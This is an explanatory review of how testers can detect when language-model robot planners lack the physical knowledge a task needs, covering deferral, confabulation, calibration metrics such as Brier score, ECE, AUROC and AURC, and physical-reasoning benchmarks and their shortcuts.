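# Detecting when a language model agent lacks the physical knowledge its task requires

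## What it means for an agent to lack physical knowledge

Language models now choose the steps that robots take and answer questions about physical scenes. Such an agent has a physical knowledge gap when its task depends on a law, a causal effect, a property of an object or a physical state that it does not know. People often have gaps like this and usually cope by asking someone or by picking up the object to feel its weight. A language model agent may do the same, or it may invent the missing fact and carry on. A tester can measure which it does, but must define carefully what to measure.

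*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the KnowNo method for deciding when a robot should ask for help, describes a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave". Suppose there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Only the user can say which one they meant. But metal in a running microwave can wreck the oven or start a fire regardless of which bowl the user meant.

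The two matters interact. A robot that knows about metal hardly needs to ask, because only one bowl can safely go in. A robot that does not know may still ask "which bowl?", and it will look careful in doing so. If the user answers "the big one", and the big one is metal, the robot has asked a sensible question, received an answer and started a fire. So a question from a robot is no proof that it noticed the physical gap. (Few current models would miss this particular fact, which is in every microwave manual. An unfamiliar coating or an unlabelled glue would be a harder case of the same kind.)

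Such a robot usually runs on two models. The planner is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in images or video, and it chooses the next step in words or code. A vision-language-action policy turns images and an instruction directly into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's current system, in which one model reasons and talks to people and another moves the limbs. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead drops the policy and lets the planner call ready-made skills such as walking, picking and opening drawers. Physical knowledge can be missing at either level. The planner may lack the knowledge that metal is dangerous, and the policy may grip a wet bowl as if it were dry, but only the planner can put a question into words.

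### Five gaps in one instruction

The microwave task has room for at least five kinds of gap, and they differ in who or what could fill them.

| What is unknown | In the microwave task | A physical knowledge gap? | What could fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law or effect | Does metal spark in a microwave? | Yes | A reference source, or a person who knows; seldom a safe trial |
| The value of a property | How heavy is the full bowl? Is the silvery one metal or painted plastic? | Yes | A measurement; a reference source, for a typical value |
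| An unseen state | Has somebody left a fork inside the oven? | Yes | A look inside; a person who was there; sometimes nothing |
| A limit of the robot's body | Can the gripper hold a full bowl level? | Yes | The robot's specification, or a cautious trial |
| A wish | Which bowl does the user mean? | No | The user |

The second row covers hidden properties, which robotics researchers often have to deal with. These are quantities, such as mass or friction, that nobody can determine just by looking at the scene. For these properties, a value from a reference source and a measurement are not interchangeable. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the two in *TriPhysBench*, a set of 410 physics questions about 200 videos. In one group of questions, the agent must often recover a quantity, such as the speed of a wrist, from the video itself. In the other, the question states what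 the video shows but withholds specifications such as an object's mass or dimensions, which the agent must look up. Sun and colleagues require that a property from a reference source match the object and the conditions before the agent uses it in a calculation. For example, a catalogue gives the weight of an empty bowl, which is too low for the same model of bowl with soup in it.

Current planners have ways to fill such gaps, but these are of little use to an agent that does not notice it needs them. For example, the planner in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) can call Google Search and read rulers, thermometers and digital displays.

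Limits of the body are the least obvious row. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes an "Embodiment Profile", a description of what a given robot can sense, reach and do, on the grounds that robots need one and coding agents never did. A planner that has this profile and declines to lift a 20-kilogram pot is responding correctly, because it knows the robot's limit and says so. It has a knowledge gap only if it doesn't know how much weight its gripper can bear.

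*Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software agents, between a specification gap and a verification gap. If a user says "give Sarah a bonus" without an amount, the specification is incomplete and the agent should ask for the amount. A verification gap occurs when the agent cannot confirm the current state of things. It should then run one limited check and either proceed or hand the matter over. Asking the user a question that a check could settle wastes the user's time and risks getting a guess.

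Many tests nonetheless combine the rows. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 50 people write questions for a robot about videos of indoor scenes, and judged that 32.4% of the 500 questions lacked something the robot would need. They then built a benchmark around five reasons to decline, none of which is an unknown physical law. Two of the reasons concern the user: a reference that fits several objects ("What is on the white cabinet?", in a room with more than one) and a matter of taste. Two others, missing information and actions beyond the robot's abilities, concern the world. The fifth, a false premise, can concern either.

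Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in Wu and colleagues' comparison, declined 42.79% of the questions it should have declined. It declined 86.30% of those with missing information and 4.40% of those with an ambiguous reference, so the overall average greatly understates how often it notices that a fact about the scene is missing.

### Ignorance, and failing to notice it

Lacking knowledge and failing to notice the lack are separate failings. An agent defers when it withholds its answer or action and instead asks, measures or stops. Abstaining, the form of deferring that most benchmarks score, means simply declining. An agent may have or lack the knowledge it needs, and in either case it may proceed or defer, which gives four outcomes.

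| | The agent acts | The agent defers |
|---|---|---|
| It knows what the task requires | Correct action | False deferral: it could have done the task |
| It does not know | Confabulation, or a lucky guess | Warranted deferral |

An agent confabulates when it gives a confident answer or plan that rests on invented facts. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an elderly user asks a robot whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot has never been in the bathroom, but it replies that the floor is dry. If the floor happens to be dry, this lucky guess looks the same as an answer based on knowledge. Likewise, a robot that takes the plastic bowl only because it is nearer looks the same as one that knows which bowl to take. A tester can tell from the agent's behavior which column a case falls in, but needs separate evidence about what the agent knows to find the row.

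In practice, a model can do better on one of these failings and worse on the other. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses pairs of simulated physics videos in which one video shows enough to answer the question and the other does not. When given no hint that "I don't know" was acceptable, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 70% of the answerable items correctly but abstained on only 10% of the unanswerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fewer of the answerable items correctly (63%) but abstained on 49% of the unanswerable ones. Both models are now old and the percentages will have changed, but the results still show that greater accuracy in physics doesn't necessarily bring better restraint.

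Noticing missing knowledge may involve both having an internal signal of it and using that signal. Pramono and colleagues also found that the internal activity of some models distinguished answerable from unanswerable videos even when the models answered both. An agent can therefore have a usable signal that it lacks knowledge and still make up an answer.

### What a confidence score leaves out

An agent's confidence in an answer is a number that the agent states or that a tester takes from the probabilities the model assigns to its options. An agent is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so a well-calibrated planner succeeds on about 80% of the steps to which it gives 80% confidence. Because calibration describes many cases together, a planner that gives 95% confidence to every kitchen step and gets 95% of them right is perfectly calibrated, even if all its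 mistakes involve metal in the microwave.

A confidence score also requires a list of possibilities. In KnowNo, the language model writes four candidate next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". If a planner is told only to heat "the bowl" and there are two, it might give half its confidence to each, and anyone who reads the scores can see the doubt. If the user instead says "the shiny bowl", a planner that doesn't know metal can spark in a microwave gives nearly all its confidence to the metal one. Its scores then show almost no doubt and give no indication of the fire risk.

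In that case, the planner lacks a mechanism, meaning a physical cause or effect that is missing from its model of the world. The fifth option helps when the right action is absent from the list, but it helps much less here because the safe action is already listed and the agent lacks only the reason to prefer it.

Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, make the general version of this argument about AI assistants that take the initiative. They say designers tend to treat ignorance as low confidence about variables the system already represents. When the system's picture of the task omits something, low uncertainty is only "confidence conditioned on an impoverished model of what matters". They distinguish known unknowns from unknown unknowns. If a robot registers that it cannot tell how heavy the bowl is, that is a known unknown, and it can lift the bowl to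 find out. But a robot that has never connected microwaves with metal doesn't know there is anything to check. In their review of existing systems, no group fully handles unknown unknowns, and web and robot agents handle only what is known. The first finding is hard to dispute, but the second seems too harsh, since KnowNo is designed to make a robot act on its known unknowns.

Some uncertainty comes from chance, and no amount of knowledge removes it. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare the question of whether a coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili would give even odds on both, but a dictionary would settle the second. Statisticians call uncertainty from ignorance epistemic and uncertainty from chance aleatoric. Both can apply to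 the same object. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin you have just been handed. You could learn whether it is biased by flipping it a thousand times, but you still couldn't be certain how the next flip would land.

The difference may not matter much to an agent that has to answer at once, because the odds are even either way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that it starts to matter when the agent can refuse, delay, or act to reduce its uncertainty. This applies to an agent that can defer.

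Whether uncertainty counts as luck or ignorance depends on what the agent can observe and represent. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that somebody who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance, so what is luck in one model of the situation is ignorance in another. Similarly, whether a bowl will slip is close to luck for a robot that has only a camera, but a robot that can first press a finger against the rim could find out.

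The TRAPSBench videos contain both situations. In some, a wall hides the outcome, and a camera on the other side would reveal it. In others, dice tumble or a ball drops through pegs, and the clip stops before the end. The simulator is deterministic, but differences too small to see in the video decide the result. An agent should decline to name a result in either case, but what it does next should differ. It can try to see behind the wall, whereas studying the same frames of the dice more closely won't help, so it can only wait or choose an action that is safe however they land.

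### From the reject option to robot planners

The idea of a machine that declines to answer is much older than language models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. A classifier with a reject option can refuse a case instead of assigning it a category, and a human expert can take over the cases it refuses.

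Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two grounds for refusal. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike anything in the training data. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the true relation between input and answer in some region. More data of the same kind does not always fix this, because the outcome may vary by chance or the true relation may have a form that the model cannot represent, as when a classifier that draws only straight lines is used on a curved boundary. A planner with no concept of sparking has much the same problem, since more examples of bowls will not help it if none of them involves sparking.

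Roboticists have approached this question by studying how robots assess their own competence. *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) describes a robot that moves through corridors, where its software works, and lab rooms, where it does not. The robot checks whether it knows its current surroundings, asks a person about its competence if it does not, and applies the answer to similar places later. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020) describes a small humanoid robot that assesses its own performance in dialogue before, during and after a task. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) breaks a robot's "self-confidence" into separate factors that a non-expert could understand.

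Language models changed the problem because a language model planner will write a fluent plan for nearly any instruction, whether or not it knows the physics. Ren and colleagues studied the problem in such planners in 2023, mostly with ambiguous instructions. Developers have since begun to test for physical limits as well. In July 2026, Parada announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether a planner can predict if a task is possible and whether it asks for a human when uncertain.

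The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (AEI Team, 2026) ranks robot autonomy from level 0 to level 5. A level 4 robot must gather missing information for itself and recognise when it has to stop. The survey found no evidence of sustained, unattended operation at that level across any broad domain.

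## What physical-reasoning benchmarks show about an agent's knowledge

A false deferral can look the same as a warranted one to an observer, so testing deferral requires first finding the limits of the agent's physical knowledge.

Researchers have built many benchmarks of physical reasoning that could supply this evidence, and nearly all require a definite answer. Pramono and colleagues note that three of the main ones, PhysBench, IntPhys 2 and the minimal video pairs, never test whether a model would decline to answer. They test only knowledge, and even then a tester has to correct their scores before relying on them.

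### Everyday choices, including tools

*PIQA* (Bisk et al., 2019) tests whether language models can choose the better of two ways to reach a household goal, all described in text. For example, the model must choose between a cotton swab and a toothpick for applying eyeshadow without a brush. The dataset has more than 16,000 training questions and about 3,000 test questions. Guessing gets half of them right. The majority vote of human participants was right 94.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% for RoBERTa, the best model of the time.

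That model score is now out of date. Bisk and colleagues thought that systems trained on large amounts of web text might eventually overtake people, partly because a web search showed that some of RoBERTa's apparent mistakes were correct.

People rarely write down that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow because it's too obvious to mention, so the fact may be missing from the text a model learns from. When Bisk and colleagues asked people to name a task and a tool for it, they kept getting forks, knives, hammers and drills. A model could match a hammer to a nail by word association alone, so the researchers showed the question writers do-it-yourself projects from a website to prompt less typical uses. One resulting question is whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a tin can or a trash bag. Answering it requires knowing which of the two is flexible.

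In about 60% of the questions, the two solutions differ by only a word or two. One pair, for example, differs in whether the filling goes "onto" or "into" a hard taco shell. A model that fails such a question has probably misunderstood the word or phrase that differs, which helps locate a gap in its knowledge.

### Objects and events on video

A robot also has to recognise physical properties by sight. *PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,002 four-option questions about images and videos. They cover the properties of objects, their positions and motions, the surrounding scene (such as its lighting or temperature), and events such as collisions. Many questions use a video or several images, since a single photograph can't show how elastic something is. For example, a question might show two balls dropped from the same height, and the model would have to pick the more elastic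 one.

On PhysBench, people scored 95.87% and GPT-4o, the best of 75 models, scored 49.49%, while guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o is several generations old, so its score doesn't show how well current models do. Chow and colleagues traced most of the errors they analysed to two causes: the models misperceived the scene, or they lacked the knowledge to interpret it. Looking again may help an agent that misjudged how high a ball bounced, but not one that doesn't know what a high bounce implies. The overall score doesn't separate these two kinds of error.

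*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that violate their expectations. The benchmark has 1,416 simulated videos, half of them physically impossible, and models must judge which events could happen. The videos test whether models recognize that objects persist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and cannot pass through one another.

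In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change course; otherwise it should roll straight on. Bordes and colleagues made all four combinations of setting (brick or no brick) and outcome (changing course or rolling straight). Each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed just by learning that a certain outcome looks odd.

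People judged 96.44% of the main videos correctly. The best language model in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.63%, where guessing gives 50%. Even this score is a little inflated, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. With 1,012 videos, the score of a model that only guessed would vary by about 1.6 percentage points from run to run, so the best of twelve independent runs would typically land between 52% and 53%. Two of the four language models scored 52.27%, no better than the best of twelve runs of guessing. On a separate held-out set, which each model attempted once, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.10%.

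More recent results are similar. In *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, October 2026), an audit of 115 video benchmarks, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57% on a sample of about 300 IntPhys 2 questions, answering each once and without tools. The standard error for that sample size is about 3 points, so the result neither shows nor rules out a small improvement since 2025.

A stricter design scores videos in pairs and gives a model credit only if it answers correctly for both. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) collects 55,000 questions from nine sources, including robot recordings and first-person video. Each video has a near-identical partner with the same question and the opposite answer. For example, a seesaw might tip left in one clip and right in the other. People scored 92.9%, and the best openly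 available model in 2025 scored 40.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Written problems and hidden laws

Models do far better on written physics problems. According to *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), an agent built on Google's Gemini models got full marks on the theory exam of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Such problems require worked answers, so guessing earns almost no marks.

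The following problem has the same form but is much easier. A 1 kg block rests on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3 and gets a short push with an impulse of 2 newton-seconds. How far does it slide? The push gives it a speed of 2 metres per second (impulse divided by mass), and friction then slows it to a stop. The distance is J²/(2μgm²), or about 68 cm, where J is the impulse, μ the friction coefficient, g the acceleration due to gravity and m the mass.

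The gap between written problems and video is large even within one family of models. On *WorldBench* (January 2026), which tests physical concepts separately, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 49.72% of the questions in the part for vision-language models, only slightly better than chance. The olympiad result came from a different system, an agent built around the model, so the comparison is loose. Still, together with the IntPhys 2 scores, it suggests that a planner's skill with written mechanics problems is a poor predictor of how well it understands a scene.

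In all these tests, the answer follows from physics the model could have learned in training. PhysGym and NewtonBench instead hide a law and let the agent look for it. According to *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent in both benchmarks sets the values of some variables, receives the exact output, and submits a law or a value for grading. In such a task, the agent might choose two masses and a distance, measure the force between the masses, and have to discover that the force falls with the cube of the distance instead of the square.

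An agent can't pass such tasks by reciting the textbook, so they are a good check on recall. But success shows only that the agent could discover the law when given as many clean measurements as it needed, not that it knew the law beforehand. A robot in a kitchen seldom has such measurements.

| Test | Size | Score from guessing | People | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | About 3,000 test questions | 50% | 94.9% | 77.1% (RoBERTa, 2019; history) |
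| PhysBench | 10,002 questions | 25% | 95.87% | 49.49% (GPT-4o, January 2025; history) |
| IntPhys 2 | 1,416 videos | 50% | 96.44% on the main set | 57% on a sample (Gemini 3.5 Flash, October 2026) |
| Minimal video pairs | 55,000 questions | 25% | 92.9% | 40.2% (best open model, 2025; history) |
| Physics Olympiad theory, 2025 | One exam | Near 0% | Varies by contestant | Full marks (Gemini agent, March 2026) |

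### How guessing inflates a score

Most of these tests require a model to choose an answer, so it will sometimes be right by luck. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40, it will get about 10 of those right and score about 70%.

If a model knows a share p of the answers and guesses evenly among k options on the rest, its expected score s is p + (1 − p)/k, so p = (ks − 1)/(k − 1). By this formula, GPT-4o's score of 49.49% on PhysBench corresponds to knowing about 33% of the answers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's 57% on IntPhys 2 corresponds to knowing about 14%.

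Those ten lucky answers also affect how a tester scores deferral. The model should defer on the 40 questions it can't answer without guessing, including the ten it guessed correctly. A tester who treats every correct answer as knowledge will expect only 30 deferrals. If the model defers on the other ten, the tester will count those deferrals as false and mark the model down for correctly reporting that it doesn't know.

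The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, but a model can also have partial knowledge or a misconception. If the model in the example can rule out two of the four options on the 40 questions it doesn't know, it will get 20 of them right and score 80%. If it instead holds a firm misconception about all 40, it will get none right and score 60%. The same amount of solid knowledge can therefore produce any score from 60% to 80%, so the formula gives a rough correction at best.

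Scoring in pairs reduces the effect of lucky guesses but doesn't eliminate it. A model that answers at random gets both videos in a pair right a quarter of the time. A model that relies only on what the two videos have in common gives the same answer to both, so it fails every such pair because the correct answers are opposite. The 40.2% score on the minimal video pairs could therefore come from a model that has the knowledge to answer about 20% of the pairs and answers the rest at random, or from one that has the knowledge to answer about 40% and gives both videos the same answer in the rest.

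Video generators often produce the same outcome when a change in the starting image should reverse it. *The Flip Test* (2026) gave these models, which produce video and don't answer questions, pairs of starting images that should lead to opposite outcomes. On simulated scenes such as a seesaw, no model got more than 5.3% of the pairs right, while guessing would get 25%. In 89% of the simulated pairs that the judges could read clearly, the models produced the same outcome for both images.

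### Labelling single questions as known or unknown

The tester can't work out from a corrected average which questions the model knew the answers to. To judge whether a deferral was warranted, the tester has to label that question by asking it more than once.

The obvious first test of a model's knowledge is to repeat the question. Bordes and colleagues found that models can give different answers to the same prompt and video even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. A model that guesses afresh each time has a 1 in 32 chance of getting a two-option question right five times in a row, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance with four options. If it guessed on 1,000 two-option questions, it would still get about 31 of them right all five times.

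Asking a question repeatedly reveals guessing only if the answers vary. A model that always picks the first option, or always picks the object that looks heavier, will give the same answer every time and will sometimes be right. Reordering the options is an easy way to detect the first habit. When Song and colleagues put each question's options in eight different orders, Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score on a typical benchmark moved by only about 5 percentage points, but its answer changed on a median of 37% of the questions. A tester who had labelled questions from a single run would therefore have mislabelled many of them.

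Rewording the question does the same for habits tied to a phrase. Changing the numbers so that the correct answer also changes is the most informative step. If the sliding block weighs 2 kg instead of 1 kg, it goes 17 cm instead of 68 cm, because the distance is inversely proportional to the square of the mass. A model that still answers 68 cm has remembered a result or ignored the mass. With a yes-or-no question, the tester can move the threshold. For example, the 1 kg block passes a mark at 50 cm but not one at 80 cm.

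Wrong answers need as much checking as right ones, because a model can fail a question for reasons other than missing knowledge. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models choose experiments, included questions that stated every physical property and asked only for the resulting prediction. Pixtral got 0.1% of them right when it had to reply within a few words. On many questions it started a derivation and ran out of room, and only one of its 1,152 replies contained a usable answer. When it was allowed two short sentences of working, it got 45.5% right. That is still poor for yes-or-no questions, but a tester who relied on the 0.1% score would have mistaken the effect of a word limit for near-total ignorance of mechanics.

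Saha and colleagues also separately tested the skills needed to answer a question about an image. Qwen2.5-VL 7B read a ruler in the image to within 5% on 83.7% of attempts. When it had to infer a property such as friction from the same kind of image by choosing between two values, it was right 53.5% of the time. When it was given all the properties as numbers, 49.6% of its predictions were correct. The model could usually read a measurement but had trouble using it. Without these separate tests, a tester might have attributed its failures to misreading the image.

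*From Priors to Perception* (2026), which tested models on videos of ordinary and physically odd events, found that good explanations did not guarantee correct judgments. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash explained the physics better than any of the unmodified open models, yet both scored below a third on the judgments. Reading a model's explanations may save effort, but it is not a reliable substitute for testing its judgments.

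Many questions will then be clearly known or unknown. If the model is right across nearly all the repetitions, rewordings and changed numbers, the tester can label the question as known. If it's wrong or erratic across them even with room to work through the problem, the tester can label the question as unknown. A question that gets the same wrong answer every time also counts as unknown, however sure the model seems, and such questions are especially valuable later because confabulation is most likely on them. It is probably best to leave the questions in between out of any count of false deferrals. The exact cutoffs between these groups are a judgment call.

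The labels also apply to only one agent in one configuration. A planner with web search can look up facts that the model alone lacks, and a new version of the model needs new labels.

### Memorised answers and visual shortcuts

A model can answer a question correctly on every repetition and still be wrongly labelled as knowing the physics. The most familiar reason is contamination, meaning that the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. A model that has memorised an answer will give it reliably even when the order changes, and often when the wording does, without being able to apply the physics to a new case. Changing the numbers in the questions and keeping the answers private both help. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, which ranks models on IntPhys 2 and the minimal video pairs, scores IntPhys 2 on 344 held-out videos whose answers are private.

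A model can also answer correctly without using the evidence a question is meant to test. Song and colleagues checked for this by withholding parts of each question. On one benchmark of expert commentary on sports and other skills, Claude Opus 5 picked the correct option in 240 of 300 cases after seeing only the options, without the question or the video. In one of those 240 cases, the correct option was the only one that used "participant" instead of "player" and the only one that didn't include a reason. On 35 of the 115 benchmarks, answering without the video scored within 5 points of answering with it.

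Models could beat 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 without any visual input, and 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest that the share rose because language models now help write many of the questions and leave recognisable patterns in them.

On the 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues could test the effect of frame order, models kept a median of 96% of their score when the video frames were shuffled. Order should matter for physical questions, since a ball that rolls up to a brick and stops is a different event from one that starts at the brick and rolls away. A model that does as well with shuffled frames is probably recognising the objects and inferring what usually happens to them.

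IntPhys 2 is harder to cheat on. The better of two models that couldn't see the video got 52%, and a model that saw one frame got 50%. But Gemini 3.5 Flash got only 57% with the whole video, so a tester could confidently label few questions as known.

The physical information may be hard to find even inside models that process the video. Researchers check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), probes on a video model called V-JEPA2-G identified the appearance of an IntPhys 2 scene with about 98% accuracy but distinguished possible from impossible events with only about 58% accuracy. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found roughly 55% to 68% accuracy on that distinction for a range of video models. A language model planner's internals may differ from a video model's,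 but the results make it less likely that models generally detect the violation and merely fail to report it.

Testers usually guard against shortcuts by running each question with the text alone, with a single frame and with shuffled frames, as the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) recommends. They distrust any question that a model still gets right. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (Osmanli, Cheng and Gong, 2026) also requires models to say when and where in the clip an event such as pouring or a collision takes place, because a model can name the event from the wording of the question without being able to find it in the clip.

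However, benchmarks should not drop every question that a model can answer without the video. Whether metal sparks in a microwave is general knowledge, and a planner that knows it doesn't need a picture. A correct answer without the video is suspicious only when the question is about something the agent has to see, such as whether a particular bowl is metal. Song and colleagues accept that a knowledge test could be exempt from the text-only check, though they applied the check to every benchmark for comparison. For labelling physical knowledge gaps, it makes more sense to apply the check to questions about properties and states, but not to questions about laws and effects.

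### From a high score to a particular object

If a model gets the sliding distance right for many masses, pushes and wordings in these written mechanics checks, a tester can reasonably assume that it will calculate the distance correctly when given the numbers. A later failure on the same kind of task then probably has another cause.

But the mass of a real block is a hidden property, and the formula doesn't supply it. If a solid block has twice the mass of a hollow one that looks the same, the same push sends the hollow one four times as far. The olympiad exam can't reveal this, because a fair exam problem states whatever the contestant needs or lets them derive it. When agents have to get the values by experiment, as in the simulated laboratory of Gao and colleagues, even the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on only 41.4% of the 35 tasks. (Part of the trouble was handling the equipment.)

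High scores don't transfer well between areas of physics either. In *WorldBench*, Qwen2.5-VL 32B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of the four scenarios by 87% to 68% and lost to it on another by 27% to 40%. Anyone choosing a planner by the overall average would have missed both differences. *IntPhys 2* covers four principles about solid objects, so a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model understands heat, glue or what happens in a microwave.

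Unfamiliar materials are harder still, because the agent may be wrong about which quantities matter. Suppose the floor has a new coating that turns tacky as it warms. The agent could measure the friction carefully in the morning and apply the formula correctly, but its predictions could be badly wrong once the floor warms in the afternoon. This wouldn't lower its score on textbook friction problems, since those problems treat the coefficient as a constant.

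## How to score confidence and the decision to defer

Once a tester knows which tasks an agent can do, they can score the agent's confidence and its decisions to defer. The agent's confidence may be too high or too low overall, or it may fail to separate tasks the agent will succeed at from tasks it will fail. Most metrics are sensitive mainly to one of these faults, so an agent can score well on one metric and badly on another.

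### Ten household tasks

Suppose a planner states its confidence in each of ten tasks and then attempts them all in a simulator, even the doubtful ones, because a tester can't check a confidence without an outcome. For each row, the last two columns show what happens if the planner acts on every task down to that row and defers on the rest.

| Task | Stated confidence | Result | Coverage | Selective risk |
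|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a plastic cup in the sink | 0.99 | Success | 10% | 0% |
| Close the fridge | 0.98 | Success | 20% | 0% |
| Put a spoon in the drawer | 0.97 | Success | 30% | 0% |
| Hang up a dry towel | 0.96 | Success | 40% | 0% |
| Wipe crumbs off the table | 0.95 | Success | 50% | 0% |
| Carry a full bowl of soup | 0.94 | Success | 60% | 0% |
| Microwave soup in the shiny bowl | 0.93 | Failure (the bowl was metal) | 70% | 14.3% |
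| Slide a heavy pot along the counter | 0.92 | Success | 80% | 12.5% |
| Peel the label off a jar | 0.91 | Success | 90% | 11.1% |
| Hang a pan on a newly glued hook | 0.90 | Failure (the glue had not set) | 100% | 20% |

Let N be the number of tasks, p the stated confidence and y the result, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between p and y, (1/N) Σ (p − y)². A perfect score is 0, and an agent that always states 0.5 gets 0.25. The score for the ten tasks is 0.170, and almost all of it comes from the two failures. The metal bowl adds 0.93², or 0.86, to the sum, while the plastic cup adds 0.0001. An agent gets its best expected Brier score by stating its real estimate of its chance of success.

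To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), the tester groups tasks by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate. The formula is Σ (n/N) × |average confidence − success rate|, where n is the number of tasks in a group and N is the total number of tasks. If all ten tasks form one group, the average confidence is 0.945 and the success rate is 0.80, so the ECE is 0.145. If the tester splits them into the top five and the bottom five, the ECE rises to 0.175 for the same planner. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, therefore asks benchmark makers to say how they form the groups, and recommends the Brier score as an alternative, since it needs no groups.

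AUROC measures how well confidence ranks successes above failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. For example, eight successes and two failures make 16 pairs of one success and one failure. If the success has the higher confidence in 14 pairs and the lower in the other two, the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

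Coverage is the share of tasks the agent takes on, and selective risk is its error rate on those tasks. If it takes on A of N tasks and fails at E of those A, coverage is A/N and selective risk is E/A. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as ∫ r(c) dc from 0 to 1, where r(c) is the selective risk at coverage c. With ten tasks, AURC is roughly the mean of the last column, 0.058. Lower is better. A planner that ranked both failures last would get 0.031, and one that ranked the tasks at random would get 0.20 on average.

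Suppose another planner has the same ten results but reports a confidence of 0.80 every time. Its calibration is perfect, with an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its AURC is 0.20, because its confidence doesn't distinguish the two tasks that fail from the eight that succeed. Its Brier score is 0.160, slightly better than the 0.170 of the planner that ranks the tasks well. Choosing between the two by ECE or Brier score would therefore favor the planner whose confidence can't be used to decide when to ask.

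Poor calibration is often the easier fault to fix, since a tester can rescale the confidences without changing their order. If the six highest confidences become 1.00 and the other four become 0.50, the ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.100, while the AUROC stays at 0.875. This overstates the improvement, because the new confidences were fitted to the same ten tasks used to score them.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how much the source of the labelled questions used to rescale a model's confidence can matter. Moon asked small open models how likely their own answers were to be right, rescaled these estimates using labelled questions, and let the models answer only above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and labels from the test questions themselves, this method did better than telling the models to answer or say "I abstain". With a threshold of 0.75,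 labels from one trivia dataset and test questions from another, it did worse.

### The price of a mistake and the price of a question

When the planner should ask depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how burdensome a question would be, so these metrics alone can't determine it. The standard rule for deciding goes back to Chow's 1970 work on the reject option.

Suppose a wrong action carries a penalty of L, a question carries a penalty of c, and the answer to a question always leads to success. If p is the agent's real chance of success without asking, the average penalty is (1 − p)L for acting and c for asking. Acting has the lower average penalty when (1 − p)L < c, which rearranges to p > 1 − c/L. If the penalty is 50 for a wrong action and 2 for a question, the agent should act without asking only when its chance of success is above 0.96.

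The rule works only if the confidence the agent compares with 0.96 is close to its real chance of success. Here are four ways of scoring the ten tasks, with the cost that results from each.

| Confidence | Brier score | ECE (one group) | AUROC | Tasks acted on | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated in the first table | 0.170 | 0.145 | 0.875 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 0.80 for every task | 0.160 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
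| 0.97 for every task | 0.189 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.00 for the top six, 0.50 for the rest | 0.100 | 0 | 0.875 | 6 | 0.8 |

Suppose a planner is right on 80% of tasks, each mistake carries a loss of 50, and each request for help carries a loss of 2. If the planner reports a confidence of 0.97 on every task, it never asks, and its average loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10 per task. If it reports a calibrated 0.80 on every task, it always asks, and its loss falls to 2. Reducing the loss below 2 requires a score that ranks the tasks by how likely the planner is to be right.

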